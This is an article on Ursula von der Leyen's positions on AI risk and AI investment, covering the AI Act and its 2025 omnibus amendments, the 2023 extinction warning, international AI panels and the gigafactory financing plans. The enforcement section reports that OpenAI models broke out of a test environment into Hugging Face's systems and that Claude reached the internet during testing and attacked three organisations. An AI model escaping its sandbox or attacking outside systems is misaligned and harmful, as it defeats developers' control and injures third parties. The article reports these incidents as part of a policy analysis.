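# Ursula von der Leyen on AI Risk and AI Investment

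## Her office and the AI Act

Ursula von der Leyen, a German Christian Democrat, has been President of the European Commission, the EU's executive, since 1 December 2019. Her European party is the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). She has spoken of artificial intelligence both as a danger and as an industry that Europe must not miss out on. Addressing the European Parliament in September 2023, she quoted a warning that AI could cause human extinction. In 2025 she made AI investment her main theme, and in September 2026 she backed calls to slow the most advanced AI. How far these positions conflict depends partly on the powers of her office and partly on the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, which her Commission proposed in 2021, set out to simplify in 2025 and now enforces.

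### What a Commission President can and cannot do

The Commission's main power is to propose laws, and almost all EU laws start as its drafts. The President has the most say in which drafts come first. According to *The 2026 State of the Union address* (Baraník, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, she sets the guidelines for the Commission's work and assigns and can reassign commissioners' portfolios. She presents her plans in the State of the Union address each September, and a work programme follows in October. The Commission also enforces some laws itself, including the AI Act's rules for the makers of large AI models.

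She cannot pass laws or spend national money. The Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council, where ministers from the 27 governments sit, must both adopt a law, and they usually rewrite the proposal first. The EU's own budget is roughly 1% of the Union's economic output, so when she announces hundreds of billions for something, most of it has to come from governments or private investors who have yet to agree.

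Her speeches on AI are poor evidence of the views of the EPP group, her party's group in the Parliament. The group is a separate body and presents its own position after her September address, as the other political groups do. She also needs votes from beyond the EPP. In *A Union that strives for more* (2019), her programme as a candidate, she wrote that she had drawn on talks with the political groups. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, thought that the programme's Green and Socialist themes had probably won over some members.

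### From a hundred-day promise to a law

In that programme, she promised that within her first 100 days she would "put forward legislation for a coordinated European approach" to the human and ethical implications of AI, as the law firm Pinsent Masons (2019) reported. EDRi found it difficult to see how the Commission could do this in the time. *Von der Leyen Commission's major projects*, from the Brussels news agency Agence Europe, reported that the commissioners' hearings had confirmed rumours of a "relatively hollow" initiative.

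As doubters had expected, the Commission missed the hundred-day deadline, which ran out in early March 2020. By then it had published a White Paper for consultation and a report on gaps in product safety law, but no bill. *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2024) dates the bill to 21 April 2021, nearly seventeen months after von der Leyen took office. In her *Statement by President von der Leyen on the political agreement* (2023), she called the Act a commitment from her guidelines and said "we delivered", which was true of the law but not of the timetable. The promise was probably a worse idea than the delay, since a bill in 100 days would have left no time for the public consultation on the White Paper.

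The 2021 bill sorted AI systems by their purpose, such as hiring or policing. It had no specific duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the Parliament was still working on its position. CICERO's *AI Act* describes the text of June 2023 as a significant update in reaction to generative AI and "foundational models", another name for general-purpose models. Von der Leyen called for quick adoption that September, and the negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. SwissCore's *Agreement reached on Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the text "now includes obligations for foundation models".

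The rules that bear most on catastrophic risk were missing from the proposal by von der Leyen's Commission. They entered the law during negotiations between Parliament and the Council, which affects how much credit she can take. The two institutions formally adopted the Act in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year.

Her case for the law was largely about trust and growth. "By focusing regulation on identifiable risks, today's agreement will foster responsible innovation in Europe," she said in the European Commission's press release on the deal, *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*. She argued that the law would support the development and take-up of AI in Europe if it guaranteed people's safety and rights, and that it would also contribute to global rules. She did not mention extinction in the release, though she had raised it in the Parliament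 three months earlier.

Meanwhile, on 24 January 2024, the Commission decided to set up an enforcer, the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Agence Europe's *AI Act* quotes the French economy ministry as saying that the office is "a service and not an agency". Unlike an EU agency, which has its own management board and legal identity, the office is a department of the Commission, and its staff work under the commissioners whose portfolios von der Leyen assigns.

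### Risk tiers and systemic risk

The AI Act places stricter obligations on riskier uses of AI. Most AI systems fall into the minimal-risk tier and carry no obligations. The Commission gives spam filters as an example. Some systems only have to disclose what they are. A chatbot, for example, must make clear to users that they are talking to a machine. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must meet strict requirements on data quality, logging, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The Act bans a few uses, including social scoring, in which a government or company rates people by their behaviour.

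General-purpose models have their own set of rules alongside these tiers. Every provider has transparency duties, such as giving technical information to the companies that build products on its model. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely, with serious effects on public health, safety, security or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Evaluation includes adversarial testing, in which testers might try to get the model to help with a biological weapon. If they succeed, the provider must act to reduce the risk.

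Of these rules, the systemic-risk duties bear most directly on catastrophe. The Act's preamble lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and failures of human control. The bans and the high-risk tier mostly protect individuals from unfair or unsafe treatment, though the high-risk tier also covers some AI in water, gas and electricity supply, where a failure could hurt many people at once.

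The systemic-risk duties govern how a company tests and secures a model, and the company itself carries out the first assessment of the danger. They do not limit how capable a model may become or how fast a company may improve it, so the Act that von der Leyen described as a guardrail in 2026 does not directly control the pace of AI development.

### The AI omnibus

According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the Act's bans were originally to apply from February 2025, its duties for general-purpose AI from August 2025 and its main high-risk duties from August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act through the AI omnibus, alongside a second bill on data, privacy and cybersecurity law. A study for the European Parliament describes the package as a simplification agenda aimed at competitiveness.

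Negotiators settled the AI part on 7 May 2026. The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council followed on 29 June. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. The dates in the omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), compare with the old ones as follows.

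| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
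| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | no such ban | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |

For some products the postponement amounts to a permanent exemption. The high-risk duties do not cover a system that was already on the market when they start, unless its maker significantly changes the design. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it for years without meeting the requirements, because under the omnibus new copies of an unchanged system also count as already on the market. Only systems for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

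The omnibus also reduces what the Act requires. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to "take measures to support" that understanding. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must add matching safety requirements to the separate machinery law by August 2028. A narrower definition of "safety component" keeps AI out of the high-risk tier if it only adds convenience or efficiency and its failure would not endanger anyone. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that firms with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover get simpler paperwork and lower caps on fines.

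Other changes tighten the law. Besides the new bans, the AI Office becomes the sole supervisor of most AI systems that, like ChatGPT, are built on the company's own general-purpose model. To supervise them, it can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and order a company to give access to the system. A company that refuses to cooperate risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

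The omnibus does not change Articles 53 and 55, which contain the duties on general-purpose models. It amends a neighbouring provision on codes of practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show compliance. The Commission must now publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and can no longer approve one by a formal legal act. According to HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking*, companies that had hoped for looser general-purpose rules "did not get their wish".

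### The charge of deregulation

Two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accuse the Commission of doing what the technology industry wanted. Their *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with the lobbying positions of large technology companies. They blame the President by name, writing that she "gave Trump and his tech oligarchs an early Christmas present". According to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), seven of eight major changes align closely with what the companies and their associations had asked for.

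That count covers the whole package, including the proposed changes to privacy law, and not only the AI Act. It also concerns the proposals of November 2025 rather than the law that the Parliament and Council passed about seven months later. A match between a lobby's wishes and a bill is weak evidence that the lobby caused the bill, since the Commission could have reached the same view for its own reasons. It is harder to answer the objection from Liberties, a civil liberties group, that the Commission skipped the impact assessment, in which it would have had to weigh the lost protection against the savings.

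The Commission's side has a practical argument and an economic one. The practical argument, given in the omnibus's preamble, is that the technical standards companies need to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities that were to supervise them. The other argument is economic. EU leaders had called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the final vote. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a brochure on von der Leyen's second year, lists "unnecessary regulatory complexity" among the things that hold European business back, and reports 12 omnibus packages in different fields.

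The practical argument for moving the dates is a good one, because a company can hardly show that it meets an unfinished standard. It defends the Commission less well, since the Commission orders the standards, and it doesn't explain the weaker training duty or the carve-out for machinery. The case for those two changes rests on cost. "Deregulation" therefore seems a fair word for parts of the omnibus, with the loss falling mainly on people whom an AI system assesses for a job, a loan or a school place. But the omnibus did not deregulate the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. They kept all their duties and gained a stronger supervisor.

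EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* argues that lobbyists have now learned they can use the period before a rule applies to reopen the rule. The systemic-risk duties were not affected this time, but lobbyists could use the same method against them later.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission had no power to punish a breach until 2 August 2026. It can now act through the AI Office to demand documents from a provider, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. The maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's highest fines, 7% or €35 million, apply to the banned uses.

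The AI Act faced its first enforcement test almost at once. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. By mid-October the EU was looking into both companies, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission sent each a request for information, asking among other things whether the attacks had hit anyone based in the EU.

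On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open before the end of the month or slip to January. As of 6 December the Commission had not confirmed this. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act covers this kind of incident. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both break-outs happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this reading some support, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks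 that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. If the exemption applies, the Commission will have no power over a dangerous model until the company decides to sell it, although a model can evidently do damage before then.

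## The 2023 extinction warning and the plan for global AI rules

On 13 September 2023, while the AI Act was still under negotiation, von der Leyen raised the risk of human extinction from AI in her annual speech to the European Parliament. The short AI passage in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (2023) is partly about industry, and it directly follows her announcement that she had asked Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, for a report on European competitiveness.

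Von der Leyen began with one sentence on the benefits of AI, saying it would improve healthcare, raise productivity and help with climate change. She then turned to "the very real threats". Her only example was a warning from hundreds of "leading AI developers, academics and experts" that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She did not say how AI might cause extinction or how likely she thought it was. She said AI had civilian and military uses and was "moving faster than even its developers anticipated", which left a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it. The rest of the passage set out a plan with three pillars, which she called guardrails, governance and guiding innovation.

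The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the warning on 30 May 2023. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories, so von der Leyen's "hundreds" was accurate. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three frontier labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign.

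The organisers kept the text to one sentence so that people who disagreed about much else could sign it. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it as easily as someone who puts it at 50%. The text also contains no policy proposals. Von der Leyen had gone a little further three days before the speech, when she said in her *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (2023) that "even the makers and inventors of AI" were calling on politicians to regulate. She relied on company heads' warnings again in 2026.

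### Does the plan fit the warning?

Written out as premises and a conclusion, her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. AI will bring large benefits.
2. Many of the people who know AI best think that the risk of extinction is serious.
3. AI is easy to get hold of and is advancing faster than its developers expected, so there is little time left to steer it.
4. Therefore Europe and its partners should lead a global framework built on the three pillars.

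The second premise rests on testimony, which is reasonable for a politician who cannot assess the science herself. But the last step needs a further premise, that the three pillars would make extinction less likely, and she did not argue for it.

For guardrails, she relied on the AI Act, and the Parliament was still trying to add duties for general-purpose models to it. She asked the Parliament and the Council to adopt the law quickly but did not ask them to strengthen those duties. Her stated aim, AI that develops in a "human-centric, transparent and responsible way", addresses the problem of biased hiring tools better than that of a model escaping its developers' control. She also proposed a single governance system for Europe and a global scientific panel that could identify a danger but would have no power to stop it.

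The third pillar was mostly voluntary. She praised seven American technology companies for agreeing to rules on safety, security and trust, and wanted companies in Europe to follow the AI Act's principles before the law took effect. All this was meant to lead to "minimum global standards for safe and ethical use of AI". Such standards would cover how AI is used, but much of the worry about extinction concerns what developers build, however their customers use it. No measure in the speech would have let a government halt the training of a dangerous model. The plan therefore dealt mainly with ordinary harms and helped against extinction only indirectly, through better science and the part of the AI Act that other people were writing.

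Under the same pillar, von der Leyen announced that the EU would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups so that they could train their models. Mangin's *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative* quotes Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, as saying that this would cut training from "months or years to days or weeks". She made the offer within minutes of quoting the extinction warning, but it probably added little to that danger, because start-ups sharing public machines were unlikely to overtake the frontier labs. The offer shows that investment was part of her message well before 2025, though it came last. It had moved to first place among the three AI pillars by November 2025, in her *Statement by President von der Leyen at the G20 Summit, Session III*.

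### Reactions to the extinction line

The speech gave the statement's organisers what they wanted. On the day they released it, they wrote in *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics* that they hoped to bring extinction risk "further into the overton window", the range of ideas a politician can voice without seeming extreme. Less than four months later, von der Leyen, the head of the EU's executive, read their sentence to the European Parliament.

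The industry association DIGITALEUROPE was less pleased. Its *Our reaction to Ursula von der Leyen's State of the European Union* (2023) quotes director general Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who liked the speech's passages on competitiveness but had one complaint, "the pessimistic portrayal of AI". She called AI "the solution to the climate crisis", a much stronger claim than von der Leyen's.

Daniela Tafani suspected the opposite, that industry had got its way. In *La Presidente von der Leyen e il "rischio di estinzione da IA"*, a post to the mailing list of the Nexa research centre in Turin, she reproduced the passage and called it a textbook case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it should control. She has a point, because three lab heads had signed the warning and von der Leyen went on to praise voluntary rules. But "capture" seems too strong a word, since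 many signatories were academics with no AI product to sell and von der Leyen was pressing for a binding law that the labs would have to obey.

A more serious complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, accused von der Leyen of enabling biometric mass surveillance in public through her AI bill. The AI passage of the speech does not mention surveillance or unfair decisions about jobs or loans. The omnibus later gave this complaint some support by delaying protection against such decisions, but the Commission did not justify the delay by citing the risk of extinction.

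### The Hiroshima process

In the speech, von der Leyen said that a global response should build on the Hiroshima process, which the G7 had begun that May. The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies, and the EU also takes part in it. On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders agreed on eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Developers who follow them look for risks and weaknesses in their systems, report incidents, invest in cybersecurity and label AI-generated content.

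Von der Leyen endorsed the leaders' statement. In the European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), she called the potential benefits of AI "huge" and urged developers to sign and implement the code "as soon as possible". She said that faster progress in AI "brings new challenges" but did not mention extinction.

The G7 had no way to check who followed the code until February 2025, when the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting scheme. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes its 39 questions, including how a company tests for risks and who inside it is responsible. Companies decide how much detail to give, and the OECD publishes their answers. It lists 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026, up to the end of November.

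OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, and a Korean preparatory school has also reported twice. The OECD (2025) named Google among the first to take part. Meta and xAI are not on the list. No Chinese developer is on it either, and the scheme's membership rules seem to exclude Chinese developers. In May, the OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations, including the French company Mistral, had pledged to use a simpler version of the questionnaire, but Mistral had not yet reported six months later.

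The reports are hard to use. The OECD does not verify them, and Bogen and colleagues found that the first 24 ran from 9 to 60 pages. Some companies described their general practices, while others added details of particular models. Bogen and colleagues recommend stronger verification. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, companies "strongly object" to any ranking because it could penalise honesty. They may be right that a ranking would drive some of them out of a voluntary scheme, but without one, a company that reports little has not much to fear.

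Wider evidence suggests that when companies can choose which AI risks to discuss, they tend not to mention the kind of danger von der Leyen had quoted. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The sample excludes unlisted labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have written about misalignment at length.

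### What she proposed at Bletchley Park

Three days after the G7 agreement, von der Leyen spoke at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park. Her proposals there, in *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), were more specific than those she made in September. Drawing on three other fields, she said nuclear physics had shown why scientists must be independent and "free to call out those risks". Airlines had become safe because the industry investigates its errors and publishes the results, and cybersecurity had improved because organisations warn each other of attacks.

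From these she derived four new pillars:

- independent scientists with public money and access to supercomputers, so that they can evaluate AI systems
- internationally accepted procedures for testing AI safety
- reporting and follow-up of every significant incident
- an international system of alerts from trusted sources

She added that a developer's responsibility should grow with its model's capability and risk, and that public authorities needed binding rules and "powers of intervention" in case self-regulation failed. She also described a possible European AI Office, which would oversee the most advanced models and could act on alerts.

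She did not mention extinction at Bletchley either, but the plan she proposed there fits the September warning better than the September plan did. Tests and incident reports directly affect the companies that build frontier models, and she wanted developers to act on problems before and after release. She still proposed no limit on what they could build. She said guardrails "are not barriers" because they let traffic keep moving.

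The final AI Act required both testing and incident reports. Practice still falls some way short of her aviation example, since after the break-outs of 2026 the Commission still had to ask the labs who had been affected.

### A climate panel for AI

Von der Leyen's model for the global panel was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research for governments. She wanted a similar body to assess the risks and benefits of AI, with "scientists, tech companies and independent experts all around the table". *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, also argued that politicians needed an independent, expert-led body to tell them what AI could do. At Bletchley, von der Leyen described the IPCC comparison as an earlier idea that the debate had since made more precise.

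The comparison has three weaknesses. Climate researchers can take their own measurements, while the companies that make frontier models hold much of the evidence about them. Saeri and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot see how a company manages its risks and have to rely largely on what it discloses. AI also changes much faster than the climate. Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that an IPCC assessment takes six to seven years. On that schedule, an AI assessment begun in early 2020, when the Commission published its White Paper, would have come out in 2026 at the earliest. IAPS's *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* adds that AI is more entangled in national rivalries than climate change is.

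Two bodies now do parts of the job. The first came out of the Bletchley summit, where, according to the UK government (2023), countries agreed to support a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio. It became the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl). The EU, the UN, the OECD and 29 countries each named an adviser, but the experts had the final say on the text. Governments, by contrast, approve the IPCC's summaries.

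The second is the UN's own panel, which the General Assembly created in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are co-chairs. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first full report is due in 2027. According to the UN (2026) press release, governments need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. Bengio said in the release that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

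Neither body belongs to the Commission, and von der Leyen can claim only a small share of the credit because so many people were calling for something similar. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, had recommended roughly this arrangement, with an independent report, a UN report and some coordination between them. Bengio leads both, which should make coordination easy but also makes them less of a check on each other.

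Publishing reports yearly largely resolves the objection about speed. The UN panel has no similar way to resolve the lack of access to private evidence, because its mandate is to synthesise existing research. The AI Office is better placed to get that evidence because it can now demand documents from providers.

The panel's independence is also in dispute. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. Von der Leyen's version would have been more open to this criticism because she wanted technology companies involved from the start.

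The UN's version of the idea has drawn the same complaint about distraction. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* objects that the panel's attention to what AI systems can do "displaces human accountability" for the harm that companies cause with them. The panel's preliminary report covers jobs, human rights and child safety, but this only partly answers the objection, which is about whether the panel holds anyone responsible.

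## InvestAI and the AI Continent plan of 2025

The summit series that began at Bletchley Park continued in Paris in February 2025 under a new name, the AI Action Summit. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), delivered on 11 February, von der Leyen said that past summits had focused on "laying the groundwork for AI safety", but that this one was about action, which she called "exactly what we need right now".

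The action von der Leyen called for was mostly investment and wider use of AI. She wanted Europe to embrace "a way of life where AI is everywhere" and denied that the United States and China had already won, because "the AI race is far from over". She said AI could make Europe more competitive, protect its security, improve public health and open up access to knowledge. She named no specific dangers. She described the AI Act as one set of safety rules for 450 million people and said that safety was "in the interest of business", then promised to cut red tape.

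She also said that the earlier summits had built "a shared consensus that AI will be safe". Governments can agree that AI should be safe, but whether it will be safe depends on technical work that nobody had finished. Her opening remarks gave some cause for concern, since she counted three new generations of models in little more than a year and noted that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within another year. She used this speed to argue that Europe should hurry, whereas in 2023 she had used it to argue for guardrails.

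Von der Leyen modeled the planned gigafactories on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva where scientists from many countries share a particle accelerator that few countries could afford alone. A gigafactory would also be an expensive shared machine, but companies would run it and sell time on it, whereas governments fund CERN. She also praised open source, which for AI usually means models that anyone can download and change. This helps small companies, but a developer can't recall a downloaded model that turns out to be dangerous, a problem she did not discuss.

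### Where the €200 billion would come from

The headline figure in Paris was €200 billion for AI in Europe, which she reached by a simple sum:

€150 billion in private pledges + €50 billion from InvestAI = €200 billion

The European AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies and investors, had pledged the €150 billion, and von der Leyen offered to "top up" that sum. Fortune (2025) reported that the EU would contribute the other €50 billion, drawing at first on existing programmes. Little, and perhaps none, of the €200 billion was therefore new public money when she announced it. The private pledge is also hard to assess, because the companies would have made some of these investments anyway.

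The name InvestAI is also confusing because it refers to two different amounts. In the speech, it means the €50 billion top-up. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) uses it for the whole €200 billion. That total included a new European fund of €20 billion for gigafactories, presumably as part of the €50 billion.

She mentioned another €10 billion for AI factories before she turned to InvestAI, and said it was "not a promise" because the spending was already under way. By her account, it comes on top of the €200 billion. The €10 billion and the €50 billion may draw on the same existing programmes, so they do not necessarily amount to €60 billion of new EU money. She also said that the €10 billion would unlock more than ten times as much private investment, but did not explain the basis for that claim.

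### How a gigafactory is financed

An AI factory is a centre with an EU-supported supercomputer that start-ups and researchers can use. A gigafactory is a much larger data centre for training very large models. The official call for bids specifies at least 75,000 advanced chips at a medium-sized site and 100,000 at a large one, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026).

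The Commission estimates that each site needs at least €4–5 billion. The EU could have paid part of this upfront, but it chose to act as a customer. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains the arrangement, which works as follows:

1. A consortium led by companies raises the money and builds the site.
2. The EU promises to buy computing time worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating countries promise at least as much.
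3. Once the site is running, the public authorities pay for their share of the computing time, normally over five years.
4. The consortium sells the remaining time to other customers.

Suppose a site costs €5 billion, of which €4 billion is for computing equipment. The EU could promise at most €680 million, and an equal national contribution would bring the public total to €1.36 billion, or 27% of the cost. The consortium would normally have to raise the whole €5 billion first. The promised public money would still help, because lenders are more willing to finance a project with guaranteed income.

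The rest of the income has to come from the market. Open Future points out that customers may include the large American cloud companies. These companies could run their part of a site outside the call's conditions on European sovereignty. The chips will also come from America, as Stan (2026) noted in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*. A European gigafactory could therefore spend its first years mainly renting American chips to American companies, although bidders that rely on a few large customers must show how they will find more European ones.

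Gigafactories would also give the AI Office more to supervise. If each of 100,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a rough figure for Nvidia's H100, the site performs 4 × 10¹⁹. A model trained on the whole site would pass the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 250,000 seconds, or three days. If the plan succeeds, more European developers would have systemic-risk duties, which von der Leyen did not mention in Paris.

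### The April plan and the September speech

In April 2025 the Commission published the AI Continent Action Plan, which covered computing power, data, skills, AI adoption and simpler rules. It aimed to establish at least 13 AI factories and up to five gigafactories, and to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The work on simpler rules led to the AI omnibus that November.

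Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, quote the plan as expecting the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They call this speculation and object to basing policy on it. They also warn about electricity use. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and Ireland's environmental regulator says the country is not on track to meet its emissions targets. Ireland is unusual because so many technology companies have settled there, but tripling data centre capacity across the EU would similarly strain power grids elsewhere.

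The Commission drew a one-sided conclusion from the expectation of a leap towards general intelligence. If such a leap is near, Europe has reason both to build computing power and to prepare for models that are harder to control, but safety was not one of the plan's five areas.

"Europe is in a fight," von der Leyen told the Parliament on 10 September at the start of her State of the Union address (*2025 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, 2025). She called a European AI "essential for our future independence" and said that the EU was "massively investing" in gigafactories and that the private sector's response had been "overwhelming". According to ChemXplore's summary of her speech six days later, *Keynote by President von der Leyen*, companies had submitted proposals worth €230 billion, more than eleven times the €20 billion that the EU hoped to mobilise.

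### What had been delivered by late 2026

Von der Leyen counted 12 AI factories in February 2025. By July 2026, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and national governments buy supercomputers, was overseeing 19, along with 13 smaller "antennas". They offer free support to start-ups and small companies.

No gigafactory exists, and by early December 2026 the EU had not chosen a site for one. The plans had meanwhile grown:

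| Date | Gigafactories | Planned total | Average per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | four | €20 billion | €5 billion |
| April 2025 | up to five | €20 billion | €4 billion |
| July 2026 | up to seven | €30 billion | €4.3 billion |

The number of planned gigafactories rose to seven because companies had shown strong interest in 2025, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Four would be medium-sized and three large. *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026) lists Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain as interested in the large ones.

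The timetable has slipped several times. EuroHPC JU's FAQ gave the planned opening of bidding as February 2026 "or later". Bidding opened on 30 July, with bids due on 12 November. In October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived and that the deadline had moved to 3 December. Three weeks remained before the original deadline, and companies rarely submit large bids early, so the lack of bids was less serious than it sounds. On 5 November the organisers moved the deadline for one of the call's two lots again, to 4 February 2027. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), governments needed more time to finish their national budget procedures and commit money.

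Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported that the sites should be running by mid-2028. The delayed lot is now twelve weeks behind the July schedule, so its sites are unlikely to open before autumn 2028, even without further delays.

Money is the main reason for the delay. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that the €30 billion consists of up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors. It also reports that 18 countries signed the joint purchasing agreement. ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) described the public part as money that the EU "plans to invest". Only €1 billion of EU money was firm when the call opened, a twentieth of the fund announced in Paris. The EU envisages adding another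 €4 billion, and national governments would match the resulting €5 billion to bring the total to €10 billion.

Some governments had hoped to pay their share from the EU's pandemic recovery fund. In March, KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI industry association, warned that these governments would have to sign contracts by June and pay out the money by August. It called this timetable incompatible with such complex projects and asked the Commission to consider changing the fund's rules. Bidding did not open until the end of July.

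The other €4 billion depends on the EU's budget for 2028–2034, which all 27 governments and the Parliament have to approve. Von der Leyen proposed a budget of €2 trillion in July 2025. In her *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*, she said that national contributions would stay constant and new sources of EU revenue would cover the difference. She had predicted in May that agreeing on new revenue would be "a difficult discussion". The EU must also start repaying its pandemic debt, at an estimated €24 billion a year according to Euronews (2025), or €168 billion over seven years. The Parliament also objected to the budget's structure, particularly the plan to combine farm and regional funds, and debated it with her in November 2025. The €4 billion for the gigafactories is only 0.2% of the proposed budget, but it can't be approved until there is a deal on the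 rest.

### The remark about human reasoning

Von der Leyen made her most disputed statement about AI in 2025 on 20 May, in the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025). She complained that the EU commits 90% of its budget at the start of each seven-year budget period and cannot react when the world changes, and she gave AI as her example. During the last budget negotiations, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She continued, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." In Paris she had attributed this forecast to "some", but in May she made it in the Commission's name.

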